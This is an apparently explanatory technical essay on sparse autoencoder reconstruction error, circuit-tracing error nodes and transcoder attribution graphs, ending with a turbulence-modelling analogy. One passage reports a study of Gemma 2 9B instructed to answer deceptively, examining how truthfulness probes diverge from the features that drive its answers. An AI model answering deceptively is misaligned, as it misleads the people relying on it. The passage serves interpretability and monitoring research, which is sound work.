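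In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the middle layers studied most closely, the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same as SAE width grew by multiple orders of magnitude at a fixed L0. The total error shrank, but the nonlinear share of it grew enough to offset this. As an invented example, an SAE with an FVU of 0.30, half of it nonlinear, has a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. So does a wider SAE with an FVU of 0.20, three quarters of it nonlinear.

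On individual tokens too, the linear error became shorter as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error mostly did not. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to make the trend certain.

If the middle-layer pattern continues, a wider dictionary alone will not remove the nonlinear error, and some of the linear error would also remain. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total FVU at layer 20, and the curve levelled off above the flat line of nonlinear error. This floor is like the constant term in OpenAI's scaling formula. Both conclusions extrapolate beyond the SAEs they studied.

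Massive activations should have little effect on the R² for the error vector, because their main direction accounts for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained. They could still make the nonlinear FVU, like any FVU, too low, by a factor of about 3.3 in Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues dropped early tokens and averaged R² over dimensions, which should make the real distortion smaller. Any remaining distortion would affect narrow and wide SAEs alike, so it would not create the flat line.

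*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the split on Gemma 2 9B SAEs specialised for clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. One would expect this if much of the linear error consists of concepts that an SAE has not learned, because a specialised SAE has fewer concepts to cover with the same number of features and so should miss fewer of them.

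### Error that the SAE introduces

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues proposed a model of what activations are made of. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts, with directions y₁, y₂, … and strengths w₁, w₂, …, plus a dense component:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + Dense(x)

The dense component could be noise, nonlinear structure or anything else that a few directions cannot represent. An SAE with m features learns the m most common concepts, but learns them imperfectly, with directions ŷ and strengths ŵ that are slightly off. The error then has three parts:

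- the absent concepts, which are the terms wᵢyᵢ with i greater than m
- Dense(x)
- the introduced error, which is the sum of wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ over the m learned concepts

The SAE creates the introduced error. This error is only the mismatch between what the model represents and the SAE's output, so it need not correspond to anything the model represents separately.

The hypothesis is that absent concepts and the dense component make up most of the linear error, and introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error. Widening an SAE adds concepts that were absent, which would explain why only the linear error shrinks.

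The cap on active features might keep introduced error from shrinking, because it makes an SAE leave out features it has learned, however large the dictionary is. A higher cap forces fewer of these omissions, and Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises. This finding doesn't establish that omissions are the cause, since a higher L0 would also help an SAE cover a concept that lies along a curve.

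They tested the hypothesis on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They used reconstructions from a layer-20 SAE as the activations, so that the SAE's own features served as the true concepts. They removed features to simulate absent concepts, added random noise to the activations to simulate a dense component, and added noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error. They then estimated the dense and introduced error from the regressions alone. The dense estimate correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the introduced estimate at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The cross-correlations were only 0.14 and 0.10.

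The method failed on a different kind of artificial data. Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of them. They had added no noise, so the estimated nonlinear error should have stayed at zero, but it changed with the number of directions removed.

For example, two rare on-off concepts might be stored in a single number h, the first minus the second. An SAE with one feature, for positive h, reproduces the first concept perfectly and misses the second completely, except when both are present. Its error therefore consists entirely of the missing concept, but a linear function of h predicts only half of the variance in that error. The other half would count as nonlinear error in the regression, although the SAE has introduced nothing.

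Superposition can push concepts missing from the autoencoder's dictionary into the nonlinear part of the error, so Engels and colleagues treat the nonlinear error as an upper limit on the error the autoencoder itself introduces. The best evidence that missing concepts are not a large part of the nonlinear error is that it stayed flat in the middle layers as the autoencoder gained features. If missing concepts were a large part, adding features should have reduced it.

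### Do the two parts behave differently?

If the hypothesis is right, linear error should look more like a sum of concepts than nonlinear error does. The length regression is one test of this. A linear function could not predict the squared length of purely random vectors centred on zero, because v and −v have the same length and are equally likely. Sparse sums of concepts are different because strengths are never negative. Suppose the concepts are perpendicular and each is either absent or present with a fixed strength s. Let a be the sum of every concept's direction multiplied by its strength when present. For any such sum x, a·x adds up s² for each concept present, which is exactly ‖x‖².

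Varying strengths weaken the relation but don't destroy it. If every strength follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between the best linear prediction and the squared length is 0.90, for an R² of 0.82. (The appendix by Engels and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.73, but its own formula works out to 0.90.)

They ran this test on the activations, the reconstructions and each part of the error for 329 SAEs. A linear function predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly. It did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error, as the hypothesis requires.

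The score for whole activations is weaker evidence than it looks. If an activation is a large fixed vector μ plus random variation g, its squared length is ‖μ‖² + 2μ·g + ‖g‖², and the middle term is linear in g. When μ is large enough, that term dominates the variation in squared length, so any activation would pass the test, whether or not it is a sum of sparse concepts.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. They used the error from a layer-20 SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, because the two parts were about equally large. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

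They then had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each of 1,000 features per SAE from examples of text that activated it. Using only the explanation, the model had to predict whether the feature would be active on other text. It scored about 5 percentage points higher on features learned from linear error.

Both differences favour the hypothesis, but both are small. An SAE explains 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error contains a good deal of structure and is not just noise. The linear error may not consist mainly of sparse concepts that a larger dictionary would capture, since an SAE leaves 54% of it unexplained. Some of that unexplained part could come from the dense component, which the hypothesis also assigns to the linear error.

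Engels and colleagues also tested whether nonlinear error is the part of a small SAE's error that persists in larger SAEs. If it is, its length on a token should help predict a larger SAE's error on that token. It did help, but it reduced the unexplained variance by at most 5%.

None of these tests measures the model's behaviour. To find out whether later layers respond to both kinds of error, the researchers replaced activations at layer 20 with the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy was recovered. Each part recovered about as much as its size would suggest, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more. This is evidence that later layers use both parts in the broad sense that the model's predictions depend on them, but it doesn't show which information in them matters. If the nonlinear part is introduced error, then that error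 raises the model's loss about as much as missing concepts do.

### A better encoder barely helps

The encoder's single quick pass is an obvious possible source of introduced error. To measure its effect, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active features fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good set of features for each activation.

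The search reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suggest that it mostly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. An exact search might do better, because gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of features. Still, the result suggests that the error comes less from the encoder than from the dictionary or the limit on active features, neither of which the search changed. If introduced error comes mainly from features omitted because of the limit, a better search under the same limit would probably not remove much of it.

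### Predicting the error from other features

Predicting the error from x is of little use to someone who has only the features, because x contains the information that the features lack. Engels and colleagues therefore tried to predict the error of an SAE on the layer-20 residual stream of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions. They tried that SAE's own reconstruction and those of SAEs on the components that add up to the stream: the preceding residual stream and the layer's attention and MLP outputs. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and an L0 near 60.

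| Predictor | Share of nonlinear error predicted | Share of total error predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The same SAE's reconstruction | about 50% | not stated |
| Reconstructions of earlier components, taken one at a time | 4–14% | 6–10% |

Engels and colleagues warn that the 50% may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. Rearranging its definition gives

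Sae(x) = x − Bx − n

Because B was fitted by regression on x, n is uncorrelated with x and Bx on the data used for fitting. But the reconstruction, Sae(x), also contains −n, so its covariance with n is minus the covariance of n with itself, which is nonzero whenever there is nonlinear error. In the threshold example, this shared term alone lets the reconstruction predict 14% of the variance in n.

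Because of the overlap, the 50% figure is poor evidence that features and errors share some deeper structure. But someone with only the reconstruction could still estimate half of the nonlinear error, which is directly relevant to whether the features form a closed description.

The earlier components are not part of the definition of n, so their percentages don't need to be discounted in the same way. They show that some of what one SAE misses is captured by SAEs elsewhere in the model, but even the best of these components leaves about 90% of the total error unpredicted.

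### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a detector can find some information in the error, the model may not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ordinary SAE features to show how much the information a detector finds can differ from what the model uses. They took a probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) that detects whether a statement is true, and applied it to a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had instructed to answer deceptively. Then they ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

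Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random ones on 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Tiwari and colleagues had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so we would expect removing them to change more answers. The experiment still shows that a probe can draw much of its signal from features that have little effect on what the model does.

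The same caution applies to *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026), which looks for information directly in the error. The paper studies membership inference, which means trying to tell whether a particular document was used to fine-tune a model. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, then trained a detector on each part.

In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detectors did worse on reconstructions than on the original activations, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six families of architecture. Differences in vector length, document length or vocabulary did not explain the result, and neither did chance, which was tested by shuffling the labels.

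This shows that the error contains information about fine-tuning documents, but not that the model uses that information, for instance to recite the documents. The information may still matter for privacy, because someone who edits only SAE features to hide what a model was trained on may leave the evidence in the error.

### Dense signals

The dense component in Engels and colleagues' model is a hypothesis, but language models do have signals that are active most of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports on features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. The density of these features appears to come from the activations, though many researchers had suspected that such features were accidents of training. Sun and colleagues removed every direction spanned by an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then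 trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what the dense features do. A group of features at layer 25 points in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. But removing the direction of one pair changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, much more than removing a random feature did. The change was far smaller when they froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence, although some other features in the group had a negligible effect.

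Steering experiments provide evidence that the model uses another group of dense features. Certain pairs in the middle layers seem to track the current topic, and what they stand for changes from one passage to the next. When Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one feature in such a pair, the generated text often shifted towards whatever that feature had marked earlier in the same passage. A language model judged these shifts by comparing the text with examples from the same passage or from elsewhere. For the pairs that responded most clearly, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear with examples from the same passage and 53% to 80% with examples from elsewhere.

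For other groups, the evidence shows only that information is present. Sun and colleagues found by correlation that some dense features follow a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and that others follow its part of speech. They inferred from the decoder's weights that a further group near the output raises or lowers the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter, but they did not test this by intervention. More than half of the dense features remain unexplained.

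All of these features belong to SAE reconstructions, so they are not in the error. They are evidence that the model has dense signals and uses some of them. An SAE with a limited number of active features has to use several for these signals on nearly every token, and it could plausibly leave part of the signals in the error. None of the experiments tests that directly.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

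Training also influences which concepts go missing. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out what the error can contain when a dictionary is optimal, in the sense that no small adjustment would lower its training loss. The analysis uses an L1 penalty of 2λ per unit of feature strength. It lets the strengths take any non-negative values instead of computing them with an encoder, so none of the error comes from encoder mistakes.

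Suppose that the error contains an unlearned concept with direction u. Let sᵢ be the concept's strength on token i, measured from its average, and let σ² be the variance of those strengths. If a learned feature has direction d, optimality requires that

λ·min(sᵢ)/σ² ≤ −d·u ≤ λ·max(sᵢ)/σ²

where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which the learned feature is off. Both directions have unit length, so d·u is the cosine of the angle between them.

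For example, a concept might be present on 1% of tokens with strength 10, with λ set to 1. If the learned feature is off on some tokens with the concept and some without it, the condition requires the cosine between them to be at most about 0.1, with effectively no lower limit. The missing concept can therefore be perpendicular or opposed to the learned feature, but it can't point in nearly the same direction, because activating the feature a little whenever the concept appeared would then reduce the error by more than it increased the penalty.

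The result is different for nested concepts. Suppose the missing concept is "labrador" and the learned feature is "dog". Whenever the dog feature is off, labrador is absent too, so the minimum and maximum are the same and the condition allows only a single cosine. At any other value, the dictionary could be improved. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary with a dog feature must include some of the labrador direction in that feature, even if the two directions are almost perpendicular. Concepts that occur independently of the learned features can stay in the error without those features taking on part of their direction.

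Which unlearned concepts remain in the error, and in what form, therefore depends on how they occur alongside the features the SAE did learn. In the idealised case, a large enough dictionary would leave no concepts in the error. Dorrell shows that adding features can lower the loss until every activation's error has length at most λ. At that point each activation can have a feature in its own direction, and the only error left is the shrinkage from the penalty.

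Trained SAEs are far from this ideal. Those that Engels and colleagues studied use other penalties and simple encoders, and Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one. When Dorrell applied GPT-2 SAEs trained on web text to other kinds of data, the clearest violations of the error condition came from computer code. Features that responded to whitespace in code had encoded formatting or byte-level details in the web text, so the dictionary was leaving out structure it could usefully have captured. Dorrell's conditions depend only on the activations and the training objective, not on the model's later layers, so they limit what information the error can contain but give no evidence about whether the model uses it.

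## Why does circuit tracing need error nodes?

Circuit tracing is an attempt to explain a model's output as a chain of effects from the prompt, through features, to the predicted token. Ideally, a small graph would explain why a model wrote "are" instead of "is" by showing that one feature responds to a plural subject and strengthens another that promotes plural verbs. Features alone can't complete this chain because every layer takes the whole activation as input, including the part the features miss. Researchers therefore add the missing part to the graph as an error node.

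### SAE errors in a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M. The SAE errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. An activation is exactly the sum of its features and its error, so both can count as intermediate steps in the model's computation. Each node in the resulting graph is either one feature or one whole error vector, at one token position.

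To find out which nodes matter, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The quantity to explain, m, is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but the node takes the value it has on the second. Running the model again for every node would be slow, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

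effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the node) · (value on second prompt − value on first prompt)

They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values to improve accuracy. They then kept the nodes whose effects were above a threshold. The same formula works for features and errors, but a feature's value is a single number, while an error's value is a vector with as many entries as the activation. One error node can therefore combine the effects of many unlearned concepts.

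They judged a circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average of m for the full model, m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit is mean-ablated (set to its average value over the data), and m(∅) is the average when every node is mean-ablated. A circuit that scores 1 accounts for all of the model's performance on the task.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons because error nodes are so coarse, so they also tested the feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the attention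 and MLP errors did less damage.

The paper doesn't explain the difference at length, but later layers receive earlier results only through the residual stream, while an MLP or attention output is just one of the terms added to it.

Mean-ablating a few features from a circuit eliminated the model's performance even with every SAE error left in place, so the errors could not do the task by themselves. The model needed both the features and the residual stream errors on this task. Marks and colleagues also noticed that circuits found with better SAEs assigned a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. A later study looks more closely at error nodes in subject-verb agreement.

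### A model with its MLP layers replaced

The connections in a graph of SAE features are only approximations, because they usually run through MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active.

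The full replacement model runs without access to the original MLP outputs, while attention works as usual. Its errors can compound from layer to layer, partly because later features receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The 18-layer model's replacement model, built with the largest transcoder, agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary text. Still, a model that predicts a different token on half of the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining the original's predictions on them.

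### An exact copy for one prompt

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt alone:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head copies from each position) and its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides activations to keep their scale under control).
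2. They replace each MLP layer with transcoder features and add the transcoder error y − ŷ, the recorded output minus the features' estimate of it, at every layer and token position.
3. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

Adding the error back makes the local model's activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. As with an SAE, this is true however bad the transcoder is, even if no feature is ever active and the error equals the entire MLP output. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain anything.

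Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the error terms are specific to the input, so the local model behaves identically to the original only on that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They also warn that the two models may reach the same output by different mechanisms.

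### How the connections become linear

Fixing these quantities leaves only linear operations between nodes, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each node contributes to another. The residual stream is already a sum, starting with the token's embedding (its initial vector). An attention head takes an average of vectors at other positions, now with constant weights, and multiplies it by a matrix. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. An MLP output is now a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant error vector.

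The input to feature t, before the feature's threshold applies, is therefore a plain sum:

h(t) = Σ a(s) w(s→t) + contributions from token embeddings + contributions from errors

Here a(s) is the strength of an earlier feature s. To find w(s→t), one carries the direction that s adds to the residual stream along every route through the stream and the fixed attention heads to the position of t, sums the results, and takes the dot product with the encoder vector of t. If s is a cross-layer feature, the sum also includes every layer it writes to. For a token or an error node, the embedding or the error vector, respectively, replaces the feature's strength times its direction. A single backward pass from t gives all of its incoming contributions.

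The edges of the attribution graph are these contributions, and the nodes are the active features, tokens, errors and possible outputs. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph contains features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These strengthen features that promote the right initials, which in turn strengthen features that promote "DAG".

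The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph takes as given. In a clearer example they give, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". A head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt", but the graph can't show this. Attention patterns are a second thing that the method copies from the original run without explaining, and they don't appear as error nodes.

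### How much influence comes from errors?

Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on errors. Both start by taking the absolute value of every contribution and dividing by the total for the receiving node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths between them. If N is the matrix of shares, the total influence is

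N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a review of replications by five organisations, describe the replacement score as the fraction of influence along these paths that comes from tokens rather than errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

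For example, take a graph with one token, two features A and B, one error node and one output:

| From | To | Contribution | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Feature A | 3 | 1.0 |
| Feature A | Feature B | 3 | 0.6 |
| Error | Feature B | 2 | 0.4 |
| Feature A | Output | 1 | 0.2 |
| Feature B | Output | 4 | 0.8 |

Feature B has an influence of 0.8 on the output. Feature A has an influence of 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through B, for a total of 0.68. The token is A's only input, so its influence is also 0.68. The error node has an influence of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 through B. The replacement score is the token's share of the combined influence of the token and the error node, which is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.32) = 0.68.

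In the completeness score, the output and feature A count as fully explained because they receive nothing directly from the error, and B counts as 60% explained. If the output has a weight of 1, the score is (1 + 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.68 + 0.8), or 0.87, which is considerably higher than the same graph's score on the previous measure.

Neither score predicts what would happen without the error. Suppose feature B is active only when its input exceeds 4. Removing the error reduces that input from 5 to 3, which turns B off. The total input to the output then falls from 5 to 1, a drop of 80%, although the error had 32% of the influence.

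Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt, with transcoders of 10 million features on the 18-layer model:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Shi and colleagues take the 0.61 to mean that 39% of the weighted influence passes through error nodes. The 39% is correct for that one graph, but it isn't an average over prompts.

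Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because their paths differ in length. A longer path gives errors more places to enter. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80% of the input at each step came from nodes other than errors, about 0.80^2.3 = 60% of the influence would trace back to tokens with the cross-layer transcoder. The same estimate for the per-layer transcoders, with 78% at each step, is 0.78^3.7 = 40%. Both estimates are close to the published scores, though this may be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

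Published graphs are usually pruned as well, because a full graph can have millions of edges. For one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The scores count a deleted node as error; Lindsey and colleagues add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. A low score for a pruned graph may therefore reflect features the researcher removed as well as features the transcoder never learned.

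A transcoder can also improve on other measures without improving its replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They also added a linear connection from each transcoder's input to its output. In GPT-2 this reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores, possibly because the connection also passes along errors from earlier layers.

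### Where the trail stops

Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere", since they affect other nodes but nothing in the graph affects them. In the original model, the error does depend on the prompt, because an MLP layer computes its output from the residual stream, which depends on the prompt. In the small example above, even if the error came entirely from the token, the graph would still assign 32% of the influence to an unexplained source, because no edges lead into the error node.

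Error nodes can defeat the purpose of the graph. In one case, a prompt used odd capitals and scrambled letters to disguise a request to write malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see which refusal features were active when the reply began, but not what in the request had activated them. They note that the transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand unusual inputs like this one.

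It is hard to say how often this happens. Ameisen and colleagues say they found interesting mechanisms in their examples despite the error nodes, but they describe the circuits as only a partial account of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues report that "in many cases, error nodes are simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers who carried out the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said this was difficult to quantify precisely. Shi and colleagues also caution against comparing that figure with an FVU or a replacement score. The figure is a share of prompts, while FVU measures variance and a replacement score measures influence, so the three do not estimate a single "unexplained fraction".

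Claims drawn from the graphs can nevertheless hold up when researchers test them in the original model. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" after a phrase such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" where it was correct. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding, which suggests the intermediate step in the graph is real. The evidence for the claim is these interventions, because the local model would have matched the original whatever its features were.

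None of these papers describes error nodes in terms of resolved and unresolved variables, but those terms apply fairly directly. An error node's contributions to later features are a closure term, measured on a single prompt. A closure model would have to estimate these contributions from the features alone, on prompts where nobody had measured them, which the local replacement model does not do.

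### What happens to the error when a feature changes?

Researchers usually test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts. The local replacement model holds its error terms constant when a feature changes. In the original model, a change to one layer alters the next layer's input, so the errors there can change too.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the local model diverges from the original. One layer after a change, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Larger transcoders did no better, and the sizes of their responses were even less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation steps explain much of the error in size, but the measurements don't separate that effect from the effect of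 holding the errors constant.

Individual connections did better. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such experiments are almost bound to confirm direct connections, because attention patterns stay fixed and the connections are linear. The informative part of a test is what happens one or more steps further on. (A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce the right outputs by skipping steps that the original model takes, which is a separate problem.)

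Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how the hard cutoff in TopK SAEs also makes predictions fail. If a change at one layer slightly raises the encoder's raw output for a feature just below the next layer's cutoff, that feature jumps from zero to a substantial strength and another drops out. A standard attribution graph contains only the features that were active before the change, so it cannot predict either jump.

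Li used public SAEs for consecutive layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, to measure how common this is. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of TopK SAEs. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. Reducing a feature's strength by only 10% changed the set of active features at the next layer in 19% to 25% of cases.

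Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then reapplies the TopK rule. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median prediction error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard one.

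The instability depends heavily on the hard cutoff. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 with a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, so that features fade in gradually from zero. The JumpReLU transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use also have hard cutoffs, so the same problem could arise there, but Li's pairs did not include any JumpReLU transcoders.

The SAE error offsets sudden jumps in the reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular features, can use only one at a time, and receives the activation (5, 4.9). It returns (5, 0), with an error of (0, 4.9). A small change upstream turns the activation into (4.8, 4.9). The second feature is now stronger, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 4.9) and the error becomes (4.8, 0). The activation has moved by 0.2, but the reconstruction has moved by 7.0, and the error has moved almost as far in nearly the opposite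 direction.

Adding the old error to the correct new features gives (0, 9.8), which is far from the true activation. The standard graph wrongly predicts that the first feature stays active at strength 4.8, but adding the old error to this prediction gives exactly the true activation, (4.8, 4.9). A wrong prediction about the features can therefore give the right activation if the mistake in the error term cancels it out.

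Li found a similar result in Pythia-70M after putting each graph's predicted feature strengths into the model at layer 4, keeping the SAE error from before the change, and measuring the effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph predicted the features much more accurately, yet its average error on the model's output was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given 0.237. On the public TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and in the unmodified model the change in SAE error cancels the excess. The test shows that keeping the SAE error fixed can make output predictions less accurate, but it covers only one task in one small model, so it doesn't show that better feature predictions always make output predictions worse.

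The choice of features near the cutoff also varies between training runs. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and tried to rewrite the graph from one run using combinations of features from another. The rewritten graph captured 85% of the original, measured by squared connection strengths, with all of the second run's features and 47% with only the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look more different than they are, because each leaves out features that narrowly missed selection.

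Li also tried to predict a change's effect two layers ahead through the features at the middle layer. This meant predicting those features, converting them back into an activation change, and passing that change through the next layer. The median error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph, so the margin graph's better feature predictions were no more useful than predicting no change. A linear prediction that carried the whole change through both layers without converting it into features had an error of 0.053. Li attributes the failure to the prediction leaving out the change in the middle layer's SAE error.

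## Does the error act like a subgrid stress?

When engineers simulate turbulence by tracking only the large eddies, they add a correction called the subgrid stress to account for how the small eddies affect the large ones. Going by the definitions, the counterpart of this stress in a feature-level description is the SAE error's effect on later features, rather than the error itself. A researcher would therefore need to measure that effect.

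### Filtering a turbulent flow

A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the Navier-Stokes equations govern all of them. Engineers cannot compute most practical flows directly from these equations because their simulations lack the resolution to represent every relevant eddy (Silvis, Remmerswaal and Verstappen, 2016, *Physical consistency of subgrid-scale models for large-eddy simulation of incompressible turbulent flows*). Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and estimates the effect of the small ones.

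The method starts with a filter A, which replaces the velocity at each point with an average over the surrounding region. If u is the velocity, the filtered velocity is ū = A(u). The next step is to work out how ū changes over time. For component i of the velocity, the unfiltered equation is

∂uᵢ/∂t + ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂xᵢ + ν ∂²uᵢ/∂xⱼ²

Here p is the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity, and terms containing j are summed over the three directions. The second term on the left describes how the flow carries its own momentum and is the only term that multiplies velocities together.

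Now apply the filter to every term. Differentiating and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then differentiating, at least for the filters normally assumed, so the linear terms keep their form with ū and p̄ in place of u and p. The product does not, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Writing A(uᵢuⱼ) as ūᵢūⱼ plus a difference τᵢⱼ gives

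∂ūᵢ/∂t + ∂(ūᵢūⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂p̄/∂xᵢ + ν ∂²ūᵢ/∂xⱼ² − ∂τᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ

τᵢⱼ = A(uᵢuⱼ) − ūᵢūⱼ

This is the original equation for ū with one extra term. The difference τ is the subgrid stress, and the extra term, −∂τᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ, is the subgrid force. A simulation that stores only ū cannot calculate either one exactly, because both depend on u.

Suppose the filter averages over two neighbouring points where the velocities are 3 and 1. The filtered velocity is 2, the average of the squares is 5, and the square of the average is 4, so the stress is 1. If both velocities were 2, the filtered velocity would still be 2 but the stress would be 0. The filtered velocity at that point therefore does not determine which stress the simulation should use.

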